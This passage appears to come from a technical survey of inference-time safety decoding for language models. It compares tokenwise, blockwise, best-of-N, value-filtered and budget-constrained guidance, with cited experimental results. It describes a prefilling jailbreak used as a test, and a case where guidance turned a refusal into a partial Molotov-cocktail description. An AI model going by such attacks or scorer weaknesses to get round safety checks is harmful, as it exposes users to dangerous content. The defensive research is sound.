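The exponential is now inside the average, whereas the tokenwise rule averages first and uses exp(λ · E[r]). This gives extra weight to tokens whose continuations vary a lot in score, because a few excellent endings raise the average a lot. The extra weight is reasonable if guidance continues to the end of the answer, because guidance can then favour those endings. The tokenwise rule instead scores each token as if the base model would write the rest without guidance, and it counts only the divergence at the next token.

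When the final score is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the average is 1 + V(e^λ − 1). In the wasp example with λ = 2, the whole-answer optimum gives "burn" a probability of 0.33, compared with 0.26 under the tokenwise rule. The probability is higher because the whole-answer optimum takes into account that later steps will favour the safe fifth of the continuations. If the scorer is perfect and guidance follows this formula to the end, 87% of finished answers are safe. As λ grows, the tokenwise rule moves towards always choosing "leave", while the whole-answer optimum's probability of "burn" falls only to 25%, the share of the base model's safe answers that begin with "burn". This limit is Bayes' rule, which Yang and Klein used in FUDGE. With an imperfect scorer, the tokenwise rule may well be safer, because it depends less on later steps to avoid unsafe continuations.

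In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the tokenwise rule does badly. One branch always earns a reward of 0.1, and the other earns 1 with a 5% chance and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so strong tokenwise guidance favors the certain 0.1, while the whole-answer optimum favors the path that earns 1. Under mild guidance the difference is small. If the branches start out equally likely and λ is 2, the tokenwise rule chooses the certain branch 52% of the time and the whole-answer optimum chooses it 48% of the time. At λ = 10, they choose it 62% and 0.2% of the time, respectively.

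The exact average is impractical to compute for real answers because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter scorer to estimate the average and compared this scorer with Mudgal and colleagues' Controlled Decoding method on mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model.

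| | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Whole-answer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems solved | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| KL divergence | – | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Competition problems solved | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| KL divergence | – | 15.27 | 7.14 |

The gains in accuracy over Controlled Decoding are small, but the divergence is less than half as large. The formula may not account for all of the improvement, because Zhou and colleagues also trained their scorer on text written under guidance and used a different loss. A scorer of the same size also raised Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than most work in this field uses, from 60.6% to 63.1% on the competition problems. None of these experiments tested safety, but a developer with safe/unsafe labels can try both formulas with one scorer, since both need only V.

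### ARGS

ARGS, from early 2024, uses a simpler version of the same idea. Khanov and colleagues score each candidate token v as

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid \text{prefix}) + w \cdot r(\text{prefix}, v)$$

where LM is the base model's output for the token, which Rashid and colleagues write as its log-probability, and w is the weight on the reward. The procedure scores the k most likely tokens and takes the one with the highest total. If the values in the wasp example served as rewards and w were 2, the totals would be −0.11 for "burn", 0.60 for "call" and −0.40 for "leave", so ARGS would always choose "call". It would do the same for any w between about 1 and 22. Below 1 it would always choose "burn". Taking the top candidate therefore makes the result insensitive to w over wide ranges and very sensitive at a few points. Real ARGS also takes r from a reward model trained on complete answers,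 so the score for "You should burn" may bear little relation to the word's true value.

A second version of ARGS divides the totals by a number called the temperature, then samples from their softmax. Lower temperatures favour the leading candidate, and a temperature of 1 gives the exponential rule restricted to the top k tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, Khanov and colleagues got more varied text than with the first version but a lower average reward, 6.56 compared with 6.87.

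ARGS is known for its gains over greedy decoding, measured on answers of up to 128 tokens from a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. In GPT-4's ratings, it won or tied 64.33% of comparisons with greedy decoding, but only 54.33% with top-k sampling and 55.33% with nucleus sampling. Because these figures include ties, ARGS may not have won more often than it lost against either sampling method. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline because it tends to produce repetitive text. In one printed example, its output includes the same question three times, about how many strings of Christmas lights the user wants to connect.

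The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, perhaps because a large w favours tokens that score well immediately but make the rest of the answer worse. The number of candidates had little effect. Khanov and colleagues saw only slight differences between 10 and 40, and in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), going from 10 to 20 candidates barely changed ARGS's reward (3.20 compared with 3.23).

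### Choosing among blocks and whole answers

Blockwise guidance leaves the base model's probabilities alone and selects from what it writes:

1. The base model writes K separate continuations of the prefix, each M tokens long.
2. The scorer rates the prefix with each continuation added.
3. The procedure keeps the continuation with the highest score, discards the others, and repeats from there until the answer ends.

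This method has no λ, so a developer strengthens the guidance by raising K. Only the order of the scores matters, not their scale. The base model writes every block by itself, which helps keep the text fluent. In the wasp example with one-word blocks and K = 4, the method chooses "burn" only if all four draws are "burn", which happens 13% of the time.

Best-of-N is the same procedure with a single block as long as the answer. The length of the block largely determines how long the user waits. For an answer of 256 tokens, if the candidates run in parallel:

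| Rule | Wait before any text appears | What the base model must supply | What the scorer rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenwise | 1 token | next-token probabilities | candidate tokens at every step |
| Blockwise, M = 32 | 32 tokens | continuations of a given prefix | K unfinished answers, 8 times |
| Best-of-N | 256 tokens, or the longest of the N answers | complete answers | N finished answers, once |

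Tokenwise guidance can stream an answer word by word, although each word takes longer than usual. Blockwise guidance streams in bursts. Best-of-N can't stream, but it can reject an answer that goes wrong in its last sentence. By then, the other two methods have already shown the user everything before that sentence.

### Controlled Decoding's experiments

Mudgal and colleagues compared these rules using PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, both as the base model and as the starting point for the scorer. The first experiment rewarded only the length of the answer, which is not a sensible goal but can be measured exactly, so the results did not depend on a fallible judge. Blockwise guidance with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Six candidates per block are enough because the choices multiply. Picking one of six blocks three times in a row selects among 216 possible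 paths, although the model writes only 18 blocks. Tokenwise guidance did worse than both methods but gave longer answers than DPO at the same divergence.

The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less favourable. With the larger PaLM 2-L as judge, tokenwise guidance improved little on the baselines. Blockwise guidance gave a substantial improvement, but neither method matched best-of-N. Blockwise guidance also fell short of best-of-N on summaries.

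Scorer quality probably explains much of the difference. Best-of-N ranked its answers with the reward model itself, which recognised the preferred answer better than the prefix scorers did, so the comparison mixes the effect of the rule with that of the scorer. On length, blockwise guidance did about as well as best-of-N when it used CD-Q, but not when it used the noisier CD-FUDGE. Mudgal and colleagues also cite a proof that best-of-N comes close to the whole-answer optimum.

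Smaller blocks gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. This is probably because short blocks differ little in quality, so more of the choices depend on noise in the scores, and every choice adds to the divergence. Mudgal and colleagues did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-N would disappear.

Some of the gain in helpfulness and harmlessness may be a side effect of length. Blockwise guidance made the answers longer, and when Mudgal and colleagues added a penalty to hold the length steady, the win rate fell. Blockwise guidance needed fewer candidates when the base model had already been fine-tuned with DPO: K = 8 on that model gave about the same result as K = 32 on the original. With K and N both set to 4 on the DPO model, blockwise guidance and best-of-N performed equally well, so best-of-N does not have an advantage at every budget.

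### Other comparisons with best-of-N

In dialogue, best-of-N also outperformed Rashid and colleagues' own tokenwise method. On HH-RLHF, best-of-10 reached an average reward of 0.17, compared with −0.88 for the tokenwise method and −1.42 for unguided sampling. GPT-4, used as a judge, chose the best-of-10 answer in 53% of comparisons and the tokenwise answer in 36%. The tokenwise method did slightly better only on summaries. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, scored answers by helpfulness minus a calibrated penalty for harm. Best-of-N again gave the best results among the decoding methods they tried.

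*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* reports that Controlled Decoding produced no meaningful improvement on the widely used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with HH-RLHF prompts, across several reward models, guidance strengths, dataset sizes and scorer designs. The same value-function design had worked in tests with answers from Qwen-3-8B, so a simple coding mistake probably doesn't explain the failure.

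The main evidence on the other side comes from *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, whose method spends more of its computing budget on the early blocks. Instead of three candidates for each of four blocks, it might use six, three, two and one. With GPT-4.1 judging harmlessness, the method beat best-of-30 at the same budget on all eight models tested, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Measured by win rate against the unguided model, its lead over best-of-30 was 1 to 12 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 5 to 14 on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. With 300 prompts per test, the smallest leads could be due to chance, but all sixteen comparisons favored the method.

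This result is compatible with that of Mudgal and colleagues, because here one small reward model scored both the blocks and the finished answers, so best-of-N didn't have the better scorer. The success of front-loading is more surprising, because reward models are least reliable on the first few tokens. Apparently the opening of an answer to a harmful request determines so much, such as whether the answer complies at all, that even a rough score is worth using there.

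### Trees and gradients

Blockwise guidance commits to one prefix after every block, so a poor choice stays in the answer. Searching over a tree of prefixes keeps alternatives available. Beam search, for example, keeps several prefixes, extends each in several ways and retains the best few overall. Liu, Cohen and colleagues used another form, Monte Carlo tree search, with their PPO value models. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, writes that such searches can recover from earlier errors, drawing mostly on work on reasoning. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which also carries several partial answers forward, but weights them so that the finished answers approximate a chosen distribution over whole answers, which the tokenwise rule fails to match.

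All these searches can find a good continuation only if the base model proposes one. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also uses the reward model to propose tokens. The procedure measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. When entropy passes a threshold, it computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens, which estimates how the reward would change if a token were replaced. It inserts the token with the best estimate and lets the base model continue to the next high-entropy point. It repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

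The method's main safety test combined harmful requests with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and the model has to continue it. All the guided methods used the same 8-billion-parameter reward model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 6.0% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% |
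| Cascade Reward Sampling (segments) | 35.6% | 4.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% |
| Gradient-guided | 26.2% | 3.6% |

Most of the method's advantage comes from the gradients. When the base model proposed the segments without gradient guidance, attacks succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the full method in the same run. The advantage was much smaller with a 3-billion-parameter base model and a weaker reward model, where attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time against the gradient-guided method and 60.5% against Cascade Reward Sampling. Best-of-64 cut successful attacks by 20 percentage points with the larger pair of models but by only 2 with the smaller pair.

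### Which rule suits which job

Best-of-N is the natural first choice for short answers because the wait is tolerable, it works with any reward model that scores complete answers, and it has the strongest evidence in dialogue. But a larger N gives it more chances to find an answer that scores well without being good. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) finds that this problem remains when success is measured by win rate, and proposes a variant that provably removes it.

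Blockwise guidance has a greater advantage over best-of-n on long answers. Suppose every 32-token block has a 5% chance of turning unsafe, independently of the others, and the scorer never makes a mistake. For a 256-token answer, best-of-4 produces a fully safe answer 99% of the time. At 2,048 tokens, fewer than 4% of unguided answers are fully safe, and best-of-4 produces one only 14% of the time. Blockwise guidance with K = 4 still does so more than 99.9% of the time, because it can replace one bad block without discarding the rest. A real scorer would do worse, since it has to make 64 choices on unfinished text. A developer who has only a full-answer reward model should first check how well it ranks prefixes, and should prefer longer blocks if it ranks them poorly.

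Tokenwise guidance suits products that must show text immediately and, in principle, cases where the safe continuation is rare. If a safe next word has a probability of 1%, four samples include it 4% of the time and 64 samples include it 47% of the time. The exponential rule with λ = 5 and a value gap of 0.9 raises the word's probability to 48% in one step. That calculation assumes the scorer scores the word accurately, and ARGS's result against the prefilling attack suggests that a reused reward model often doesn't. Tokenwise guidance therefore depends on a scorer trained on prefixes and tested on the base model it will guide. Without one, a developer who needs streaming would do better with blocks of about 32 tokens and a larger share of the candidates at the start.

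## Setting how strongly the scorer intervenes

Any rule for applying a score needs a strength setting, and a developer can make it too weak or too strong. In the wasp example, where the answer begins "You should" and the dangerous next word is "burn", the exponential rule with λ = 2 still chose "burn" about one time in four. Raising λ to 7 cuts that to 1%. But at λ = 7, if a noisy scorer gives two equally safe words scores that differ by 0.1, the rule doubles the odds of one against the other. The rule adjusts the odds like this at every token, even in answers that were already safe, so the user may get odd wording, a missing fact or a needless refusal.

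A developer also can't tell from the number 7 how much harm will remain or how many good answers will change. Recent methods replace this number with a limit that a developer can state in advance. The limit can apply to the share of safe answers that guidance changes, the average harm across answers, or the harm in any single answer.

### Filtering out low-value tokens

Einbinder and colleagues replace exponential weighting with a cut-off, c. In value-filtered decoding, the procedure may choose a token z only if the prefix has a value of at least c once z is added:

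$$q(z) = \begin{cases} p(z)/Z_c & \text{if } V(z) \ge c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Z_c is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. Dividing each passing token's base probability by Z_c gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all distributions that avoid the excluded tokens. That divergence is −log Z_c.

With c = 0.4 in the wasp example, the filter removes "burn", whose value is 0.20, and the probabilities of "call" and "leave" rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The expected value is 0.91, compared with 0.72 under the exponential rule with λ = 2, but the divergence is 0.92 instead of 0.23. However, when every token passes, the filter leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, which the exponential rule almost never does.

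Scoring the whole vocabulary would be slow, so the procedure works by trial:

1. The base model draws one token, and the scorer rates the prefix with that token added.
2. If the value is at least c, the procedure keeps the token.
3. If not, the base model draws 39 more candidates, and the procedure keeps the first one that passes.
4. If all 40 fail, the procedure takes the candidate with the highest value.

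The last step lets a token enter the answer even if the scorer rates it below the threshold. The fallback rate, apparently the share of answers that needed this step at least once, stayed below 10% at nearly every setting but was about 70% at the strictest setting on HH-RLHF prompts. Changing the number of candidates from 10 to 80 made no visible difference to harmlessness or helpfulness.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with exact values could never lower the chance of a safe answer. With almost any threshold c, every answer that starts with a value of at least c would end safely. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so if a prefix has a value of at least c, at least one possible next token does too. A finished answer has a value of 1 or 0, so the filter would block every token that completes an unsafe one. A developer could therefore choose a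 low c to interfere with the base model as little as possible. But real scorers make mistakes, and in the tests a low threshold achieved very little.

### The bound on false interventions

The filter makes a false intervention when the value dips below c on the way to an answer that would have ended safely. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values,

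$$P(\text{value ever falls below } c \mid \text{safe answer}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\;\middle|\;\text{safe answer}\right]$$

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, divided by the odds at the start, (1 − p)/p. This ratio starts at 1 and is never negative. Among answers that end safely, its expected next value always equals its current value so, by Ville's inequality, it has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k.

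Suppose p = 0.9, so the odds of an unsafe ending start at 1 to 9. For the value to fall to 0.1, those odds must rise 81-fold, to 9 to 1, which can happen in at most 1/81 of safe answers, or 1.2%. A fall to c = 0.5 needs a ninefold rise, so the bound is 11%. For c = 0.8, the bound is 44%.

For a mixture of prompts, the average in the formula equals the overall ratio of unsafe to safe answers, because prompts with a high p contribute more of the safe answers. At c = 0.5, the bound is 19% for a base model that answers safely 84% of the time and 32% for one that does so 76% of the time. The true rate can be well below the bound. In the bleach example, c = 0.7 would block "could", whose value is 0.60, and so change the safe answer "You could die". That answer makes up 37.5% of the safe answers, while the bound is 58%.

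### Calibrating a learned scorer

The fair-game argument fails once a learned estimate replaces the exact value. If the scorer rates every prefix 0.2 too low, or its scores fluctuate, many more safe answers will score below c, and a single score below c in 200 tokens is enough to count.

Einbinder and colleagues' scorers ranked answers well but were poorly calibrated. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, they rated the safe one higher about 95% of the time, even when they used only the first quarter of each answer. The two answers could come from different prompts, so a scorer that only recognised dangerous questions would also do well on this test. As probabilities, the scores were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

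Conformal risk control, a statistical technique, restores a guarantee on the rate of false interventions. The developer has the base model answer a set of held-out prompts and keeps only the answers that the judge labels safe. The scorer rates every prefix of these answers, and the developer records each answer's lowest rating. The developer then chooses an acceptable rate of false interventions, α, and sets the threshold c as high as possible while allowing no more than about a fraction α of the answers to have a lowest rating below c. With α = 5% and 860 safe answers, roughly the number Einbinder and colleagues had for HH-RLHF, a small-sample correction allows up to 42 answers below the threshold.

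A new safe answer then has at most a 5% chance of being changed. This holds for any scorer because the developer has measured how often its scores dip on safe text. With a poor scorer, the developer has to set c lower, so the user loses protection from harm, but the 5% limit still holds. In the tests, the measured rate of false interventions followed α closely.

The guarantee requires new prompts and answers to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it lapses when the base model changes. It is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and any particular set can be unlucky. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a stricter formula for safety detectors. With m safe examples and a target rate q, the false-positive rate is at most

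$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 860 examples and a target of 5%, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 9.6%. The same paper points out that control of false positives puts no limit on the share of unsafe cases that a detector misses. That applies equally to value-filtered decoding, where a developer can meet any α by setting c to zero and doing nothing.

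### What the filter did in tests

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B, with prompts from HH-RLHF and two collections about harmful requests, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The main comparisons used 500 prompts per setting. The harmlessness and helpfulness figures below come from a smaller run, of about 200 prompts judging by the standard errors, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. Without guidance, 84% of answers were harmless on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails.

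| α | HH-RLHF: harmless | helpful | unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | helpful | unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

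A setting that disturbs only one safe answer in twenty gives no measurable safety benefit. A clear gain requires an α of at least 0.25 on HH-RLHF and a higher α on BeaverTails.

On HH-RLHF at α = 0.05, the share of harmless answers didn't rise, even though the filter probably intervened in most of the answers that would have been unsafe. It changed 16.8% of all answers. If it changed 5% of the safe ones, as the calibration implies, they account for about 4 of those 16.8 points. The other 12 or 13 points must be answers that would have been unsafe, which is more than three-quarters of all such answers. It seems that the filter usually replaces a token when an answer is becoming harmful, but the base model then reaches a harmful answer through other tokens that score just above c.

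An unnecessary intervention can also turn a safe answer into a harmful one. The base model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail and suggested reading about the term's history. With α = 0.25, the filtered answer departed from this response mid-sentence, added a disclaimer about educational purposes and began to describe the device. In a more successful case, a request for tips for an aspiring jewel thief produced advice on appraising jewellery.

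The fall in helpfulness is less bad than it looks, because on prompts like these some of it is what the developer wanted. The judge is instructed to count an answer as helpful if it does what the user asked, even when that is a crime, and to count a safe alternative as unhelpful.

HenDav, in *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, the notes to a downloadable scorer for this method, reports the same conflict between guarantee and effect. The notes recommend a threshold of about 0.3 and say that the conformal threshold, about 0.80, "barely intervenes" and leaves the rate of unsafe answers close to the base model's. (High thresholds mean light intervention in these notes, the reverse of the paper's convention, so anyone using the scorer should check which way its scale runs.)

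Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS, Controlled Decoding and a tokenwise version of Cascade Reward Sampling, using the same scorer for all of them. The filter's answers stayed much closer to the base model's because it left many of them unchanged, while the other methods changed every answer. This is the clearest reason to prefer the filter, since its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as the other methods' and sometimes better, but with no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

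### Errors in the score

A cut-off should also be less sensitive to scoring errors, because an error matters only if it pushes a token across the threshold. In the wasp example with c = 0.4, errors of up to 0.19 change nothing. Under the exponential rule with λ = 2, errors of that size can shift about 19 percentage points of probability between words. The cut-off loses this advantage when many values lie near the threshold. With c = 0.9, the slightest error could exclude "call", which has a value of exactly 0.90.

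To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the scores at every step. The strongest noise had twice the standard deviation of the scores. The table shows the share of harmless answers.

| Prompts | Base model | Filter | Filter, strongest noise | Exponential rule | Exponential rule, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
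| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

The filter did better than the exponential rule in 14 of 15 comparisons, across five noise levels and three sets of prompts. But the exponential rule ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths in the main experiments. Since values lie between 0 and 1, that setting changes the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings to imply similar limits on the value, as their theorem requires, but this meant comparing a firm filter with very light guidance. The large gap on PKU-SafeRLHF also comes from α = 0.85, which left only 11.6% of answers unchanged and which Einbinder and colleagues advise against. On HH-RLHF, where α was 0.45, the gap without added noise is 3 points and could be due to chance.

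The noise test also doesn't count false interventions, in which the filter changes a safe answer. Noisier scores fall below the threshold more often, so the filter may have kept its safety gains partly by making more of these changes.

### One judge for labels and verdicts

One judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled the scorer's training answers, picked the safe answers for calibration, and graded the guided answers. In one of the three sets of experiments, it was also the base model. Einbinder and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 280 examples, half safe and half unsafe, and found that they matched on 256 (91.4%). They had also revised the judge's instructions by hand to bring its labels closer to their own.

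The judge agreed with the authors fairly well, but its 8.6% disagreement rate is high relative to the rates of harm being measured. At α = 0.45 on HH-RLHF, it called only 6.5% of the guided answers unsafe. Disagreements may also be more common on guided answers, because the filter steers towards text that the judge is likely to pass, harmful or not. The experiments don't test whether people, or an unrelated judge model, would find the guided answers safer by the same margin.

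### Putting a price on harm

The filter's setting limits interference. Chittepu and colleagues let a developer limit average harm instead. They train one reward model for helpfulness and a second model for harm, called a cost model, and combine them into a single score:

$$r_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \lambda \cdot \text{cost}(y)$$

Here λ is the price of harm in units of helpfulness, and has nothing to do with the λ of the exponential rule. Suppose the base model writes three answers to a risky question:

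| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full but risky | 3 | 2 | **3.0** | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Careful | 2 | −1 | 2.0 | **2.6** | 4.0 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | **6.0** |

Given a risky answer, a careful answer and a refusal, best-of-N picks the risky answer if harm carries no penalty, the careful one if the penalty is moderate, and the refusal if the penalty is high. Developers often set this penalty by hand. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation calculates it from a budget, τ, which is the highest average harm the developer will accept.

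The calculation starts from the RLHF objective of high reward and low KL divergence, and adds the condition that the average cost must not exceed τ. For any given λ, the best distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to p(y) · exp(r_λ(y)/β), where β is the weight on the KL divergence. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost under this distribution never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the right λ. The search tries the middle of a range, moves to the upper half if the average cost is above τ and to the lower half if it is below, and repeats.

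The search for the penalty strength doesn't require generating new text, because it reweights a fixed set of answers, in this case 20 for each of 2,000 prompts. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the search 10,000 times on resampled data, which took about two minutes. They used a penalty strength near the top of the resulting range in case real prompts differed from the calibration set.

They checked the result by applying best-of-20 to Llama-3.2-3B with different budgets:

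| Budget τ | Price λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The measured cost stayed within every achievable budget. The developer can also tell from the price when a budget is close to the limit of what the base model can do. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies the price by ten but lowers the cost by only 0.14. Chittepu and colleagues chose budgets of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the unguided models had different average costs, so the budgets don't represent any outside standard of safety.

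### Where the guarantee applies

The theory concerns probabilities of whole answers, so it suits methods that choose among finished answers. Best-of-N approximates the distribution in the theory, and Chittepu and colleagues advise making N at least as large as the number of answers per prompt used in calibration. With a smaller N, the selection can't move as far from the base model as the calibration assumed, and the weight set for the scorer will be wrong.

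Tokenwise guidance doesn't reproduce the distribution over whole answers. A developer can still use the calibrated penalty weight in a tokenwise score, but without a guarantee that the average cost will meet the budget. Chittepu and colleagues call this use a heuristic.

They also prove an upper bound on the error from using a finite calibration set, but it is far too loose to be useful. Even if rewards, costs, β and the largest allowed price were all 1, the error term from sampling 20 answers per prompt would be about 350, even though the cost itself can't exceed 1, so the measured costs are much better evidence that the calibration works.

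A limit on the average cost can also allow rare but very unsafe answers. If 99 answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −4.75, which is within a limit of −4.

### Comparison with fine-tuned models

Chittepu and colleagues compared calibrated best-of-20 with two safety fine-tuning methods. Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning to optimise helpfulness under a cost limit, and SafeDPO adds safety labels to DPO. The Llama test used 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, with separate 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models as judges. Safe RLHF had the best overall balance. Best-of-20 at λ = 0.6 was more helpful than SafeDPO and roughly as harmless. With no penalty for harm, best-of-20 gave very harmful answers, while raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. The tokenwise methods were more harmless than the unguided model but less helpful.

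GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10. It also put Safe RLHF first and found best-of-20 comparable to SafeDPO, but its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed across λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores, so both of its ratings seem to reflect general quality.

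That explanation is plausible, but the judges and the guiding models may also share a notion of harm that an outside judge doesn't. The reward and cost models used as judges come from PKU-Alignment, the group that created BeaverTails, and the guiding models were trained on BeaverTails data. Human ratings at the three settings would help decide between the explanations. For now, the calibration reliably hits a target on a cost model, but there is weaker evidence that users would notice the difference.

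### A budget for each answer

InferenceGuard limits the harm in each answer separately. In this method, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, introduced, every answer starts with a safety budget of 10, and a cost model charges for harmful content as the answer grows. If successive pieces of text cost 0, 4, 3 and 5, the remaining budget goes from 10 to 10, 6, 3 and −2. Once it reaches zero, the procedure assigns the answer a huge penalty, whatever its other merits. (The actual formula also includes a discount of 0.999 per token.)

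The decoding procedure tracks the remaining budget as part of its state, alongside the prefix, because the same next sentence may be acceptable with 8 points left but unacceptable with 2.

A critic of about 0.7 billion parameters takes as input the base model's hidden states and the remaining budget. Separate outputs predict whether the answer will finish within budget and how good it will be. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five answers from the base model for each training prompt. The procedure then generates 128 candidate blocks of 32 tokens, penalises those that are over budget or predicted to end over budget, and keeps the best quarter for the next round. If no candidate is acceptable, it generates candidates once more, avoiding the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed ones.

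An "almost surely" safe procedure stays within the budget with probability one. If going over budget carries an infinite penalty, any procedure with a positive probability of doing so has an infinite expected penalty. So if the best possible procedure has a finite expected penalty, it must be almost surely safe.

The guarantee assumes that some procedure can answer within budget, that costs are never negative, and that the hidden states contain everything needed to predict costs and later text. Most importantly, it covers the optimal procedure, whereas InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty, a learned critic and a limited number of candidates. The assumption about negative costs is also doubtful in practice, since many of the average costs that Ji and colleagues report are below zero. Unless the procedure counts negative costs as zero, they could restore budget that an answer has already used.

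The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which has. An answer counted as safe if it stayed within budget, and a higher reward meant a more helpful answer.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| ARGS guided by the cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
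| Best-of-200 with the safety budget | 60.07% | 7.51 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

With Alpaca, about one answer in eleven still went over budget, so the practical method is not almost surely safe. With Beaver, 100% of answers stayed within budget, but even if that result covers all 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate could still be nearly one in a thousand. The same cost model guided the search and determined which answers counted as safe, so these percentages measure how well the search satisfied that model. A different judge might have found harm in some of the answers that stayed within budget.

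The ARGS results show that a safety rate means little by itself. ARGS stayed within budget mostly because its answers were very short, and the printed examples are barely grammatical. InferenceGuard kept or raised the reward but slowed generation. An Alpaca answer took 71 seconds with the critic, compared with 1.1 seconds unguided.

Ji and colleagues also ran best-of-500 on Alpaca with a fixed penalty weight of 5 on harm instead of the budget. The average harm score was lower with the fixed weight, −1.27 compared with 0.42, but only 52% of answers stayed within budget, compared with 66%. The fixed weight kept lowering the scores of answers that were already safe, which did not make the dangerous ones safer. Ji and colleagues set the weight by hand, and Chittepu and colleagues' calibration might have chosen a better one, but it would still have targeted the average. For a product where avoiding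 one very harmful answer matters more than slightly lowering the average, a budget for each answer is the better target.

None of these prompts were jailbreaks, which Ji and colleagues left to future work. They published a journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, in 2026.

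## What guidance costs at run time

InferenceGuard made answers take about 65 times as long to generate. Most methods slow generation much less, but researchers report the overhead in different units: model calls, floating-point operations, minutes on a particular graphics card, or tokens per second. The same method can look efficient in one unit but not in another. Leaving aside one-time training, a developer comparing methods needs to know how many tokens the base model processes for each token the user reads, how many the scorer processes, how much memory the scorer takes, and how long the user waits for the first word.

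### Counting operations

A language model performs about two floating-point operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. A base model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, and a scorer with 1 billion weights needs about 2 billion. These figures exclude attention, which relates each token to earlier ones and takes up a larger share of the computation as the text gets longer.

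If the scorer rates ten candidates for every token, it performs 20 billion operations and adds 125% to the base model's work. If it can rate all the candidates in a single pass, it adds only 12.5%. With best-of-16, the base model writes 16 tokens for each one the user reads, and the scorer reads all 16. That comes to 16 × 18 = 288 billion operations, or 18 times plain decoding. The same arithmetic covers other methods and larger scorers:

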